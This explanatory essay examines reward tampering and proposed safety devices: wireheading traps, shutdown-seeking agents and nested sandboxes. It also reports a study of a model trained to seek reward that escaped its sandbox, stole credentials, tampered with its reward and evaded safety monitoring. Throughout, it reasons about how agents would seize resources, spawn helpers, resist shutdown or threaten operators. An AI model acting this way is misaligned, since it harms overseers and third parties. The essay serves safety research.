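Critics have mostly attacked the first assumption. Like Turner, they argue that a trained system may never try to maximise reward, in which case it won't form hypotheses about where reward comes from. Cohen responds with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to treat the score as evidence of what it should be doing, work out what raises the score, and do that. He thinks an agent that learned this strategy in games would find it useful elsewhere too.

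The example shows that some tasks require an agent to pursue a score deliberately, but it is less convincing about what the agent would do outside those tasks. A person who plays a game for points in the evening need not pursue points the rest of the time. Even if Cohen is right about this, the first four assumptions support only the conclusion that the agent would tamper. To compete for energy, the agent must also value the distant future and lose nothing by working to protect it. Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent should not behave this way.

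He also doubts that a smaller version of the disaster would occur. An agent too weak to take over would expect people to switch it off as soon as it did anything that looked bad, so tampering would be a poor plan. On this view, a moderately capable agent that plans well would behave, and would become dangerous only once it could take over.

### A reward that comes once

An agent guards its reward signal because more reward is still to come. Designers could instead offer a single reward of 1, after which no further reward counts. If the agent is certain it has received that reward, every action is worth 0 to it, so it has no reason to protect the signal.

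Suppose the agent assigns probability $\varepsilon$ to a reward of 1 never having arrived, and that some action would secure it in that case with probability $q$. The action is then worth $\varepsilon q$, while resting is worth nothing. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand and $q$ is one half, the action is worth 0.0005. The agent will therefore act if there is no penalty for acting, but rest if the penalty is 0.001.

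Bostrom makes the same point about an AI whose goal is to produce at least a million paperclips. It can never be certain it has succeeded, so it keeps making paperclips in case it miscounted, and it might build an enormous computer to check. He also objects to letting the AI stop at 95% certainty, because it might reach 95% by a method no person would have chosen. Danaher admits he doesn't know what to make of these arguments, because it is hard to say which outlandish possibilities deserve attention.

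An agent that maximizes paperclips can miscount them because they are out in the world, but AIXI cannot doubt that it received a past reward, because it treats its record of rewards as given. This certainty helps, but an agent loses it if it understands that its record is stored in a physical memory that can fail. Unfortunately, an agent that can find and edit its own reward counter probably understands this.

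### Could the agent change its expectations instead?

When a host of Hear This Idea asked Cohen whether an agent could hack its memory to forget every time it missed a reward, he replied that he knew of no model of the world, consistent with the agent's experience, in which this would maximise reward. The question was a version of the idea that an agent could rewrite its memory to make itself believe that it is perfectly safe, which may seem easier than guarding anything.

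The switch-off example supports him. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% risk of being switched off at each step, the agent expects a return of about 50. If it erased its belief in the risk, it would then expect 100. But it has to decide whether to make the edit using its current beliefs, which put the risk at 1% and the return at about 50 even after the edit. The edit is worse than doing nothing, because the edited agent would never take precautions. For the same reason, the agent would not choose to lower its own discount factor.

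Tomasik suggests that the crucial difference between agents is when they evaluate an action. A current-reward-function agent evaluates an action before taking it, so it has no reason to corrupt its goals. An agent that evaluates afterwards can rewrite its scoring to give the action it just took the highest possible score. Eurisko's overnight shutdowns were closer to this second case.

If designers compute reward from an agent's beliefs, the agent can raise its reward by editing those beliefs. This is another way to control the reward signal, and the high reward still ends when someone switches off the machine. A far-sighted agent would therefore secure the machine before editing its beliefs. An agent would become harmlessly complacent only if it edited its beliefs first, by mistake or because it didn't look far enough ahead.

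### When an agent would stop

The formula for the gain from protection comes to zero in only two cases: when $\gamma$ is 0 and when $h$ is 0.

An agent with a discount factor of 0 maximises only its next reward. A fixed cut-off, such as the end of a task, has a similar effect, because the agent gains nothing by preventing events that would happen later. It may still do a great deal of damage before the cut-off. *Superintelligence 12* lists short time horizons, along with goals that take few resources to fulfil, as ways to make large investments in infrastructure less attractive. However, people want AI systems for long projects, and Cohen expects many developers to build agents that plan far ahead for this reason.

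In the other case, the reward stays at its maximum whether or not the agent does anything. *Universal agents and utility functions* discusses a bargain that Orseau and Ring called the Simpleton Gambit, which offers an agent maximum utility in exchange for its incapacitation. An agent that values only the utility it will experience should accept if it trusts the offer, but one that judges the future by its present goals should refuse, because it could not pursue them once incapacitated.

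Trust matters because $h$ is the agent's own estimate of the risk. Even a perfectly secure signal will not make the agent stop if the agent doubts its security. The agent must either be certain that the signal is secure or face a penalty for effort that outweighs what it expects to gain by reducing the remaining risk. An agent with nothing to gain is indifferent between acting and not acting, so designers need to make it choose inaction when all actions score the same.

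Cohen considers an agent designed to plan as if nobody will ever press its off-switch, so that it has no reason to interfere with the switch. It might still write a helper program to protect its reward, because a plan that needs one machine to manage it constantly is fragile. Switching off the original agent would then leave a powerful system devoted to "securing the reward channel to a (possibly powered off) computer". Other AIs might not stop the helper. If they also wanted reward, Cohen argues, the first agent could offer to secure theirs as well, and they would have no reason to refuse.

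The conditions for safe incapacitation must hold before the agent takes control of its reward, because a far-sighted agent that expected to become idle afterwards would have good reason to build its helpers first.

### A model trained to seek reward

To test how far a reward-seeking model will go, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained one they call Hacker-Opus, described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. It is in the same class as the company's Opus models, and they trained it in 80 real training environments that they knew it could exploit. They think ordinary training might plausibly produce a similar model without Anthropic's efforts to prevent and detect reward hacking.

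In simulated cybersecurity tests, Hacker-Opus escaped from its restricted environment, stole credentials, and attacked internal systems and those of outside companies to get an answer key. One simulation was based on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. In another, the model found notes from an earlier agent that had considered attacking Hugging Face and decided against it for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus checked that the target appeared to be real and attacked it anyway. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, gave dangerous weapons advice to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack.

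The model's written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. But the model appeared well behaved when a test had no clear grader, or when misbehaving would not earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues describe it as a seeker of reward "on the episode", meaning the single task it was working on. They found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond that task.

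This is roughly what the switch-off calculation predicts for an agent whose horizon ends with the task. Hacker-Opus had no reason to care whether anyone shut it down afterwards, and apparently didn't care. But the short horizon did not make it passive, and any damage to another company's systems would outlast the episode.

The negative findings offer only limited reassurance. Qi and colleagues warn that this model's misalignment is very hard to detect with ordinary behavioural tests, so such tests could also miss a tendency toward self-preservation. The harmful acts they report were attempts to earn a reward or secure a score, and they don't show what the model would do with permanent control of its reward signal. A system trained on projects lasting months, with reward arriving throughout, would have much more reason to keep itself running.

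## Traps meant to disable an agent that becomes too capable

Some researchers have suggested using an agent's interest in its own reward as a safety device. Designers would make a huge reward available to the agent, but collecting it would shut the agent down and would be too difficult for any agent below a chosen level of capability. An agent below that level would keep doing its job, while a more capable one would take the reward and disable itself before it could do anything worse. One name for such a device is a wireheading trap.

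The proposals for these traps are informal, and most are posts and comments written between 2017 and 2026 on LessWrong and related forums, where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. No single paper sets out the idea in full. Several proposers did not know whether anyone had suggested it before, and some called their own versions naive or half-baked. Nobody appears to have tested such a trap on a capable agent.

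### The proposals

Alexey Turchin, who writes about catastrophic risks, described a "wireheading bomb" on LessWrong in June 2017. He repeated the text almost word for word in *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021), so a later proposal dates the idea to 2021. *Catching Treacherous Turn* compares containing an AI to running a nuclear power plant, with several independent layers of defence. The bomb is part of the last layer, which is for an AI that has already escaped.

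Turchin describes two main versions of the trap. In one, designers leave the reward function readable in the AI's source code. An AI that tries to improve itself has to open that code, where it discovers that it can give itself the maximum reward. It does so and stops. In the other, the reward function is in a remote box protected by cryptography, and the designers secretly keep a string of numbers that makes the box return the maximum reward. Turchin argues that this is better than an ordinary off-switch because the AI would not resist it and would even help people use it.

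In 2018 he proposed a design centered on the lock itself, in a comment on *Robust Delegation* by abramdemski and Garrabrant (2018), an essay on how an agent can pass its goals to a successor. A task of known difficulty, such as breaking a cipher or building nanotechnology, would protect the reward function. The lock would work like a fuse, since an AI clever enough to complete the task would hack its reward and stop.

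That April, Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist then at Harvard, had named the underlying intuition the "Lebowski theorem", after the idle hero of a Coen brothers film. The tongue-in-cheek theorem holds that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task "harder than hacking its reward function". According to *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, Bach was responding to stories like Bostrom's about an AI that makes paperclips.

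The essay *The Lebowski Theorem* tries to make the best case for Bach's claim. An AI able to turn the solar system into paperclips could more easily bribe someone to change its source code, or corrupt the camera that counts the paperclips. The usual reply, from Omohundro, is that a machine that understands its goal will see that neither trick achieves it. Supporters of Bach's claim can answer that a machine that understands "winning at chess" so well should also understand "don't endanger anyone", in which case alignment would be easy. This answer confuses understanding an instruction with caring about it. Bach's claim is plausible for a reward maximiser but false for Omohundro's machine, and it doesn't establish that even a reward maximiser would do nothing further after hacking its reward.

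A LessWrong contributor coined the name "wireheading trap" in 2022. The contributor wanted an action that is very hard for an AI below some level of capability and very easy for one above it. The action should also be worth vastly more to the AI than anything else it could do, but otherwise have little effect on the world. The contributor's example was carving a childish insult into Mount Everest in letters ten metres high. An AI that could only send messages would find this very difficult, but one with advanced nanotechnology could do it at once and would have no reason to bother with humanity.

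Other contributors noticed that an AI that wanted the insult to exist might kill anyone who could erase it. One suggested rewarding the combined action of carving the letters and then shutting itself down. Another proposed replacing the mountain with a command that fills the AI's reward buffer, the memory where its reward is stored, and then turns the AI off. An AI inclined to wirehead could then do so without acting on the physical world.

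Unlike Turchin's fuse, that command can be used by any agent, so whether an agent uses it depends on what the agent wants, not on how capable it is. Developers could use the command to find reward-seekers early, but they would get no work out of a reward-seeker because it would switch itself off almost immediately. Adding a lock would let them use the agent until it became too capable.

The most ambitious version, from 2026, uses wireheading as containment that needs no trap. According to the proposal, any sufficiently capable system will notice that a simulation it controls provides utility faster and more reliably than the outside world. If the system also loses its sense of time, it can no longer plan or protect itself, because both require representing a future. Operators could recognise this state because the system would stop responding to inputs that arrive in sequence. No dangerous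 system could fake this, according to the proposal, because faking it requires a sense of sequence.

A dangerous system that still has a sense of sequence could fake having lost it by not answering. Another problem, acknowledged in the proposal, is that current hardware provides no basis for building such a trap. Corrupting a computer's clock would just crash it. A system stuck in a loop of high reward would have something valuable to protect, and making each moment feel longer would make the next one more valuable. Designers who want an agent to have no future can have the trap cut its power.

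### One design, step by step

These proposals can be combined into a single design, illustrated here with the agent from the earlier worked example. That agent earns 0.8 a step and has a discount factor of 0.99, so honest work is worth 80 to it in total. Its designers add a command that the agent can use only with a secret key, and they publish a puzzle whose solution is the key. They also tell the agent exactly what the command does.

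Solving the puzzle should require more computing power, or better methods, than a safe agent would have. A cryptographic puzzle has two advantages over Mount Everest. Designers can adjust its difficulty precisely, and an agent can solve it without acquiring power over the physical world. But designers know how hard it is only for existing methods, and a new algorithm might let an agent solve it years early. That would be fairly harmless, since it would shut down an agent that was still safe. It would be worse if an agent were poor at breaking ciphers but very good at manipulating people, because it could become dangerous without ever solving the puzzle that would shut it down.

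When the agent enters the key, the command gives it a reward of 1,000, and no later reward counts. The same command then cuts the power and disables every copy the designers know about. Turchin's original bomb relied on the agent to stop by itself. A reply on LessWrong in 2017 pointed out that an agent with nothing left to gain might still do anything, and that any programs it had started would keep running. Cutting the power stops the agent and some of those programs.

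Training must use only the intended reward, not the reward from the trap, as the contributor who proposed the reward-buffer command wanted. Otherwise, in the simplest policy-gradient method, one lucky guess that earned 1,000 would change the network 1,250 times as much as an ordinary step that earned 0.8. The agent would probably learn to guess keys in the middle of every task.

Excluding the payout from training creates a different problem, because the agent has to want a reward it has never received. AIXI would want it once it had good evidence that the command worked, but Turner's rubbish-collecting robot would not. The late o3 checkpoint falls between them, since invented documents about its grader were enough to change its behaviour. Nobody knows whether the promise of a single enormous reward followed by shutdown would influence it in the same way.

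The closest current research takes a different approach. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes giving a model, before reinforcement learning begins, a motivation to score highly on its current task. When the model later exploits a flawed grader, training should strengthen this fairly harmless motivation instead of something like a long-term drive for power. A spillway is the channel that carries excess water safely past a dam. The motivation is supposed to be easy to satisfy, so developers wouldn't need to shut the model down.

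A spillway therefore depends on training to reinforce the desire for reward, which a trap's designers try not to reinforce too strongly. Redwood Research still expects some of the same side effects. Making score-seeking prominent may lead a model to cheat earlier and more often, and the model may come to use its skills only when a score is at stake. The group had experiments under way when it published the proposal, but no results.

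Researchers have tested a related method in a simple grid world. When people press a stop button, the system redirects the agent's sensors and controls to a simulation where the agent still registers reward, so it has no reason to learn to disable the button. This is evidence that people can keep rewarding a simple learner while stopping it from acting. However, people choose when to press the button, whereas the agent itself triggers a wireheading trap.

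### Choosing the size of the prize

Suppose that an attempt on the lock means giving up honest work for good, whether or not it succeeds. If the agent puts its chance of success at $p$ and the prize is $W$, it will make the attempt when

$$pW > 80$$

With a prize of 1,000, the agent tries as soon as it sees an 8% chance. At that point it will fail 92% of the time, and its owners will have lost its work for nothing. A larger prize makes this worse:

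| Prize | Lowest chance at which the agent tries | Value of raising its chance from 90% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40% | 18 |
| 1,000 | 8% | 90 |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 900 |

The last column shows a more dangerous effect. An agent with a 90% chance of opening the lock is already above the level at which its designers wanted it to stop. But if acquiring more computers could raise its chance to 99%, those computers would be worth 90 to it, more than its entire job is worth, so it has a strong reason to seize resources immediately before disabling itself.

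A prize of 200 looks better on both counts, but it must also be worth more to the agent than ordinary tampering. At a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that captures its reward signal and holds it at 1 forever gets a return of up to 100, which is less than the prize. At 0.999, that return rises to as much as 1,000, so the prize would have to be larger, which would bring back the early attempts and the incentive to acquire resources. The trap is therefore easiest to design for short-sighted agents, which are also the least likely to need disabling.

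All this assumes that the agent can't raise its signal above 1 except through the trap. Another objection from the 2017 discussion was that an AI able to rewrite its code could also rewrite the upper limit on its reward. If it can set its reward to any number and keep running, no fixed reward will induce it to shut down. Opening the lock on the trap therefore has to be easier than gaining control of the reward signal in any other way, including ways the designers have not thought of.

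### Attempts that fail

The 2022 contributor recognised the problem of wasted effort but did not know how to make a trap irresistible above the threshold and unattractive below it. The calculation gives a partial answer for a puzzle that the agent can solve only by trying keys one after another. The agent's chance of success is the share of the keys it has the computing power to check. With a prize of 1,000, it starts trying when it can check 8% of them, so across a 12.5-fold range of computing power it abandons its work and may still fail. Designers can move the whole range upwards by making the puzzle harder, but they can narrow it only by reducing the prize. A prize of 200 still leaves a 2.5-fold range.

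The agent wastes more time if it loses little reward by failing. Suppose an attempt takes five unrewarded steps, after which an unsuccessful agent goes back to work. It will then try for a prize of 1,000 even if its chance of success is only about 0.45%. If that chance stayed the same each time, it would need more than 200 attempts on average, or over 1,100 steps without useful work. A sensible agent would lower its estimate as it kept failing and eventually give up, but it would start again whenever it acquired a faster computer.

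Turchin responds to this problem by proposing a lock that makes the AI's attempts to open it useful. The AI might solve equations or invent nanotechnology while trying to reach its reward. Equations are a reasonable choice, but nanotechnology is a bad one because the AI would have to acquire a very dangerous ability before the trap could stop it, while it was still pursuing its reward.

Another contributor to the 2022 discussion suggested keeping the prize out of the agent's planning. The part of the agent that scores actions would give the prize no weight until the agent could easily open the lock, and the agent would assume that the prize would never count. An agent that couldn't open the lock would then have no reason to try or to prepare. Once it could open the lock easily, the prize would count and the agent would shut itself down.

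An agent that doesn't hold that assumption will avoid the trap or destroy it if it foresees the change in its scoring. By its present scoring, the trap is worth nothing and honest work is worth 80, so giving up its work to shut itself down would be a bad outcome. The grid agent that walked around its user had the same problem, and Everitt and colleagues solved it in a similar way. The contributor did not know how to build the assumption into an agent reliably.

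The agent also has to believe the offer. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that the command will deliver the reward, a reward of 1,000 is worth 500 to it, and it will try the lock only if it sees at least a 16% chance of opening it. Developers regularly test models with fake opportunities to misbehave, which gives later models reason to suspect that a real trap is another test. Redwood Research wants its score-seeking models to believe developers who promise them reward. That trust would help here too, but developers will have to keep their promises to earn it.

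### Preparation and helpers

In correspondence with Turchin, Stuart Armstrong objected to the wireheading bomb because an AI might create helpers to protect it while it enjoyed its reward. A comment on *The Lebowski Theorem* argues that an AI that only hacks its reward will be turned off within days, but one that first builds another AI to maintain the reward can keep receiving it until the sun burns out.

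The combined design deals with much of this by giving the reward only once. But the agent can still gain from a helper that makes the reward more likely. If the agent has a 10% chance of opening the lock and a helper would raise it to 99%, the helper is worth 890 in expected reward. *Reward button alignment* describes a similar danger, in which an AI that wants someone to press its reward button might secretly create modified copies of itself to gather resources and power around the world. Such helpers might keep running after the original agent had shut down.

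Turchin agreed that helpers might be a problem and suggested using the reward before the AI had created many of them. That means setting the lock at a fairly low level of capability, which makes the agent less useful.

Impatience would limit how long the agent prepared. At a discount factor of 0.99, an agent with a 90% chance of success would spend at most nine steps raising it to 99%, because a longer delay would reduce the prize's expected value by more than the extra certainty would add. At a discount factor of 0.999, it would spend up to 95 steps. These limits do not depend on the size of the prize. Another forum proposal would give a robot a deliberate weakness that it would exploit if it escaped human control, and would make the robot impatient by rewarding speed. If the prize shrank by 10% with each step, the agent with a 90% chance would not wait one step to raise it to 99%. But an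 agent with a 10% chance would still spend about 20 steps getting to 99%, and could do a lot of harm in that time.

Designers who reward speed with a shrinking prize must also decide when it starts to shrink. If it starts when the agent is first switched on, an agent that is still weak will rush its attempts. If it starts when the agent escapes, the designers need a reliable way to detect an escape, and they could connect that detector directly to an off-switch. One reply to the robot proposal made a similar point, calling the proposal an off-button that is pressed automatically when the agent escapes.

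A contributor to the 2022 discussion suggested instead that the agent choose at random among plans that are good enough, like the quantilising agent in Everitt and colleagues' experiments. An agent that accepted any plan with at least a 90% chance of success would have no particular reason to prefer the plan with extra computers. It might still pick that plan by chance, and would do so often if most of the acceptable plans involved seizing resources.

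Turchin's secret string creates a further incentive because people hold it, and Armstrong warned that an AI might behave badly enough to force them to use it. By the calculation above, with a prize of 1,000, an AI that saw more than an 8% chance of succeeding would stop working and misbehave. Operators can avoid this incentive by never using the reward as an emergency brake and by keeping an ordinary off-switch that gives no reward. Some designers have instead tried to make shutdown the agent's goal, which raises the same problem more directly.

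Turchin sees more promise in strings that trigger an infinitely negative reward. Operators could place them around things they want an escaped AI to leave alone. This might keep a reward maximiser away from a particular computer, but it would also give the AI an overwhelming reason to disable anyone who might show it such a string.

### Developers who try again

When a trap works, its developers are left with a machine that has switched itself off. Contributors to several of the discussions expected the developers to find the cause, fix it and start again. Suppose ten projects each build a trap that stops a dangerous agent 90% of the time. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten traps work is about 35%. In practice the chance would probably be lower, because each repair would favour designs that don't switch themselves off.

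A comment on *The Lebowski Theorem* drew a parallel with one explanation for the apparent absence of alien civilisations, which is that they all wirehead themselves. The commenter was unconvinced by this explanation, because in any large population the individuals who resisted wireheading would survive and spread. Competing AI projects are subject to similar selection.

One advantage of a deliberate trap over an accidental flaw is that the developers know why the machine stopped. If they agreed in advance to treat the shutdown as evidence that their system had become too capable, the trap would give them time for other safety work. But a company would lose money while its product was switched off, and removing the trap might take a few minutes, so the warning's usefulness depends on how willing the developers are to act on it.

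### Manheim's safety valve

In 2019 David Manheim, who has written on how measures fail when agents optimise them, used Bach's joke to make an argument about research priorities. He suggested that hackable rewards already provide some safety, because an AI that learns to hack its reward has no need to become more intelligent. A system whose developers have done nothing about safety may therefore get stuck before it is dangerous. If safety researchers make reward hacking harder without solving the whole problem, they may allow systems to grow past that point, so a little progress in safety could be more dangerous than none.

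Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often writes about AI safety, replied that a superintelligent AI would protect its hacked reward, and that the surest protection would be to take over the universe. Otherwise, its developers would shut it down and try a different design. Another commenter thought the AI could more easily edit its own expectations, but Dai answered that it would have no reason to, given its current expectations.

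The word "wireheading" has been used for two different things. Suppose a robot gets reward for the number of blue pixels its camera sees. It might hold a blue screen in front of the camera, in which case it will have reason to guard against someone taking the screen away. Or it might notice that its reward goes up whenever a certain program produces a large number, and rewrite the program to produce that number constantly, without realising that the program is its own mind. In the second case, the robot has broken itself by accident and no longer has any reason to care about the rest of the world.

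Manheim's valve works best if AI systems fail in the second way, but a sufficiently capable system is unlikely to do so because it would understand what it was editing. Another commenter agreed that a very short-sighted AI might destroy itself by running a high voltage through its own reward wire, but thought it would be hard to build an AI that failed in just this way. If the AI had first written a program that valued current in that wire, the program would keep running after the AI was destroyed, recover the burnt circuit boards from the rubbish and use everything it could reach to power them.

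In reply to Dai, Manheim restated his claim, arguing that superintelligence would result from a long training process and that a system would have to get through the earlier stages without wireheading to reach it. Dai found this more plausible than the original claim but doubted that safety researchers could do much about it. He argued that developers want systems that do useful work, so they will secure any reward channel that their systems hack, whether or not safety researchers help.

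Events since 2019 mostly support Dai. Models have learned to exploit flawed tests during training without becoming inert, and they have kept gaining capabilities. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) reports that developers now find and fix such flaws by hand as they appear, and predicts that this will eventually fail because AI systems' ability to search for new flaws is growing rapidly.

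If that is right, part of Manheim's worry still holds. Developers fix the flaws that weak systems can find and leave those that only stronger systems can find, so the first system to escape its intended task may be able to defend its reward. Safety researchers could not prevent this by leaving flaws alone, since developers would still fix them. A deliberate trap would at least leave one flaw available at a level of capability the developers had chosen, provided it remained the easiest flaw to find.

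## Agents whose goal is to be shut down

A wireheading trap fails if the agent doesn't care about reward or finds a better source of it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes making shutdown the agent's only final goal. An agent that reached this goal would no longer be running, so it would have no captured reward to guard.

If the agent could reach its own off-button, it would press it immediately and do no useful work, so designers would have to put an obstacle in its way. Goldstein and Robinson call their approach "beneficial goal misalignment". Shutdown is easy to define and achieve, unlike the human goals that many safety proposals try to give an AI, and designers can require the AI to do useful work before it can shut down.

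### Locking away the off-button

Designers who worry that an AI will learn to hack could give it the goal of pressing a shutdown button, and lock the button in a safe protected by cryptographic codes. They would offer to open the safe once the AI had finished its tasks. The AI would have to work for access unless it learned to hack, in which case it would open the safe itself and shut itself down.

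Designers who worry about internet access could instead put the shutdown protocol on a website. The AI would behave safely while offline, and once it got online it would look up the protocol and shut itself down. For a robot confined to a locked room, they could put a clearly marked shutdown button just outside the door. In another of Goldstein and Robinson's examples, designers give an obedient AI the goal of shutting down but also order it not to, so it can shut down only if it has learned to disobey.

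### Why shutdown might be a safe goal

Goldstein and Robinson claim three advantages for their proposal. One is that shutdown is easier to specify than a goal like human flourishing. Designers could define shutdown as using less than a certain amount of computing power, and could train the agent by giving it a large reward whenever it pressed a shutdown button. The same goal would work for an AI that ran a business and for one that wrote code.

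Goldstein and Robinson concede that an agent with this goal might learn to value pressing the shutdown button for its own sake. It would then gain by disconnecting the button so that it could keep pressing it forever, which is a form of wireheading.

It is also unclear what would have to stop running for such an agent to be shut down. When Goldstein and Robinson posted a draft on LessWrong in 2023, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asked what "itself" would mean to a language model that runs as many short-lived copies and can train modified versions of itself. One of the two researchers replied that an AI with human-level general intelligence would probably have some idea of what counted as itself. That idea might be wrong, however. In the published paper, Goldstein and Robinson warn that an AI that identified with every similar system might try to destroy the world to make sure that all of itself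 was gone.

The second claimed advantage is that the agent has nothing to do after it succeeds. Unlike Bostrom's paperclip maker, an AI that has shut down cannot keep checking whether it succeeded. An AI that is still running also cannot falsely believe that it has shut down, since, as Descartes argued, anything that thinks can be certain it exists.

Any precautions must therefore come before shutdown. An AI that expected only one attempt at shutdown might first disempower people so that they couldn't stop it. Goldstein and Robinson answer that people might block such a plan, so trying to shut down right away would be more reliable. They add that people who noticed the plan could let the AI shut down.

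An agent whose goal is to be shut down has more reason to disempower people first if it can't try again after failing. Suppose an immediate attempt at shutdown has a 90% chance of success, and disempowering people first would raise that to 99%. If failure has no consequences, the agent should try immediately and consider other plans only if that doesn't work. If failure is final, it should disempower people first unless they have at least a 9% chance of stopping it from doing so. Designers should therefore let the agent try as many times as it wants.

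The third advantage is that the goal acts as a tripwire, disabling the agent when it develops a dangerous ability. An AI has reason to evade an ordinary tripwire, but a shutdown-seeking AI has reason to trigger this one. If it shut down before doing any work, its designers would learn that their barriers were too weak. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that the tripwire does not help if training has given the AI some other goal and it imitates a shutdown-seeker until its release.

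### Threats

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had already raised the main objection to such agents in *Corrigibility* (2015). An agent that values shutdown highly but can't reach the shutdown button might do harm so that its programmers press it.

A reply to the draft explained why this differs from ordinary extortion. Suppose an AI threatens to blow up a building unless it gets $100 for a staples factory. People will try to shut it down, which would stop it from making staples, so it has some reason not to threaten them. A shutdown-seeking AI has no such reason, because being shut down is its goal. It may also carry out the harm instead of threatening it, if that gets it shut down faster.

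In the draft, Goldstein and Robinson answered that successful manipulation would do no significant harm because it would only lead to a shutdown. But this ignores the harm the AI might do to get itself shut down. The published paper has a better answer, which is to make misbehaviour a less effective way to get shut down than work. If an AI that should draw cute animals produced disturbing pictures to get itself turned off, its designers could give it a "slow shutdown", cutting its computing power until it was too weak to manipulate anyone but not quite turning it off.

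For this to deter the AI, people would have to leave a misbehaving system running, and the AI would have to expect them to. That may be realistic for disturbing pictures, but after a serious attack almost anyone would want to switch the system off completely. Another commenter recommended the opposite, shutting the AI down at the first plausible threat. This would limit the damage, but the AI could then get itself shut down by making a threat instead of doing its job.

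Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs only to test a development process, then deploying AIs with other goals. Users would no longer face an AI trying to manipulate them into turning it off, but the deployed AIs would lack the tripwire.

### Restarts, refusals and successors

An AI that wanted to stay off permanently would have a reason to stop people from restarting it. One commenter thought it might disempower humanity before shutting down, and another suggested it might start a nuclear war so that nobody would be left to repair or power it.

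Goldstein and Robinson think an AI that wants only a temporary shutdown is more likely to cause trouble, since it might set up defences to keep people from permanently disabling it while it was off. They expect an AI that wants permanent shutdown to have less reason to protect itself, but the commenters' examples involve an AI with that goal. Designers could try to make only the next shutdown count toward the AI's goal, much as a wireheading trap can give reward only once. The AI would then be indifferent to being restarted, but whoever restarted it would have a machine with no remaining goal and unpredictable behaviour. If training instead taught the AI to shut down as many times as possible, it would want to control both the off-switch and the on-switch.

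The AI might also refuse to work, so Goldstein and Robinson's draft proposed two buttons, one for a "happy shutdown" that the AI wants and one for a "sad shutdown" that it wants to avoid. Operators could threaten an idle or destructive AI with the sad shutdown. This would restore the deterrent, but it would also give the AI a reason to keep people away from a button, which the proposal was supposed to prevent. The published paper leaves the idea out.

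A shutdown-seeking AI might build other AIs to do its work. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to make them shutdown-seeking too, because it would worry about unsafe creations just as people do. But a commenter pointed out that it could build an assistant with other goals and control it only until people accepted the work and granted the shutdown. The first AI would have no reason to care what the assistant did after that, since it would no longer exist.

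### Learning a different goal

Training may also produce a goal other than shutdown. Gwern argued that a general-purpose model rewarded for pressing a button in one simulated world would learn to press it only there, because it could easily tell that world from the others. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how an agent that wants to shut down may come to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake. It could then stay on indefinitely to keep taking them.

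In a reply to Gwern, one author suggested telling a language model in plain English that its goal is to be shut down. Conitzer (2026) points out in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that a prompt only partly determines what a model does. If training has taught the model to complete every objective, it might postpone shutdown to finish its other work, and might make major changes to the world in the meantime.

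### Conitzer's nested sandboxes

Conitzer extends the proposal by putting the AI inside two sandboxes, restricted environments that limit what it can affect. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weaker, and a fast, simple shutdown button lies just outside it. The AI's primary goal is to be shut down, and it should help people if it can't reach the button.

Designers should make it easy for the AI to leave the inner sandbox by using any ability that worries them. If they fear manipulation, they could let the AI out when it solves puzzles about what other people think. These puzzles must be easier than manipulating the people the AI talks to. Designers could also make a single visit to a particular public website shut the AI down, which would cover both internet access and the ability to persuade someone to visit the site.

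Conitzer expects that designers could make it rational for an AI to give up on escape after a short while and get on with its work. He worries more about an AI that works well for years, until people depend on it, and then escapes. Puzzles that an AI either solves immediately or never solves would reduce this risk.

He also sets out assumptions under which the design would provably prevent dangerous AI. For every dangerous set of abilities, some weaker set must be enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must test an AI with abilities between the two before they build a stronger one. That AI must immediately escape and press the button, and the developers must then stop building stronger AIs.

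Suppose a single number measures an AI's ability, and that an AI can escape the sandbox at 5 and becomes dangerous at 8. Developers who go from 4 to 9 in one step get no warning. Developers who build an AI at 6 are warned when it shuts itself down, but the warning is useless if they then strengthen the sandbox and continue. Conitzer accepts that these assumptions are strong, and presents the argument mainly to show how much could go wrong.

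### Making every reward negative

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) found a way to make an idealised agent seek its own death without training it to press a button. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no observations or rewards and takes no actions. They prove that a reward-maximising agent treats death exactly like entering a state where it receives zero reward forever.

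Zero is the worst possible reward if rewards run from 0 to 1, but the best if they run from −1 to 0. Take an agent that earns 0.8 per step and has a discount factor of 0.9, then subtract 1 from every reward:

$$\text{original rewards:}\quad \text{live} = \frac{0.8}{1-0.9} = 8, \qquad \text{die} = 0$$

$$\text{shifted rewards:}\quad \text{live} = \frac{-0.2}{1-0.9} = -2, \qquad \text{die} = 0$$

The agent avoids death under the original rewards and seeks it under the shifted ones. If it can't die, the shift doesn't change its behavior, because good work still gets a higher reward than bad work.

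The effect depends on what the agent believes about death. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but it changes them here because death has no reward that designers can shift. AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can add up to less than 1, and Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the chance of death. If the agent instead believed that death was a state whose reward shifted along with the others, dying would be worth −10 in the example, and the agent would choose to live. An agent certain that it would always receive another observation would not believe it could die.

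AIXI also becomes more confident of survival the longer it survives, since it can never observe its own death. Suppose an agent initially considers it equally likely that every step carries a 10% risk of death and that no step carries any risk. After surviving 20 steps, it assigns the risky case a probability of about 11%, and after 50 steps, about 0.5%. It may still believe that an untried action, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. A death-seeking agent whose milder attempts had failed could therefore turn to more drastic ones.

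If rewards are negative and 0 is the highest reward the agent can give itself, wireheading is also worth no more to it than dying, even if it can hold its signal at 0 forever. Dying is better if the agent thinks someone might repair the sensor, whereas an agent with positive rewards would guard the sensor. Negative rewards no longer have this effect if the agent can write a positive number into its reward signal or expects people to restart it.

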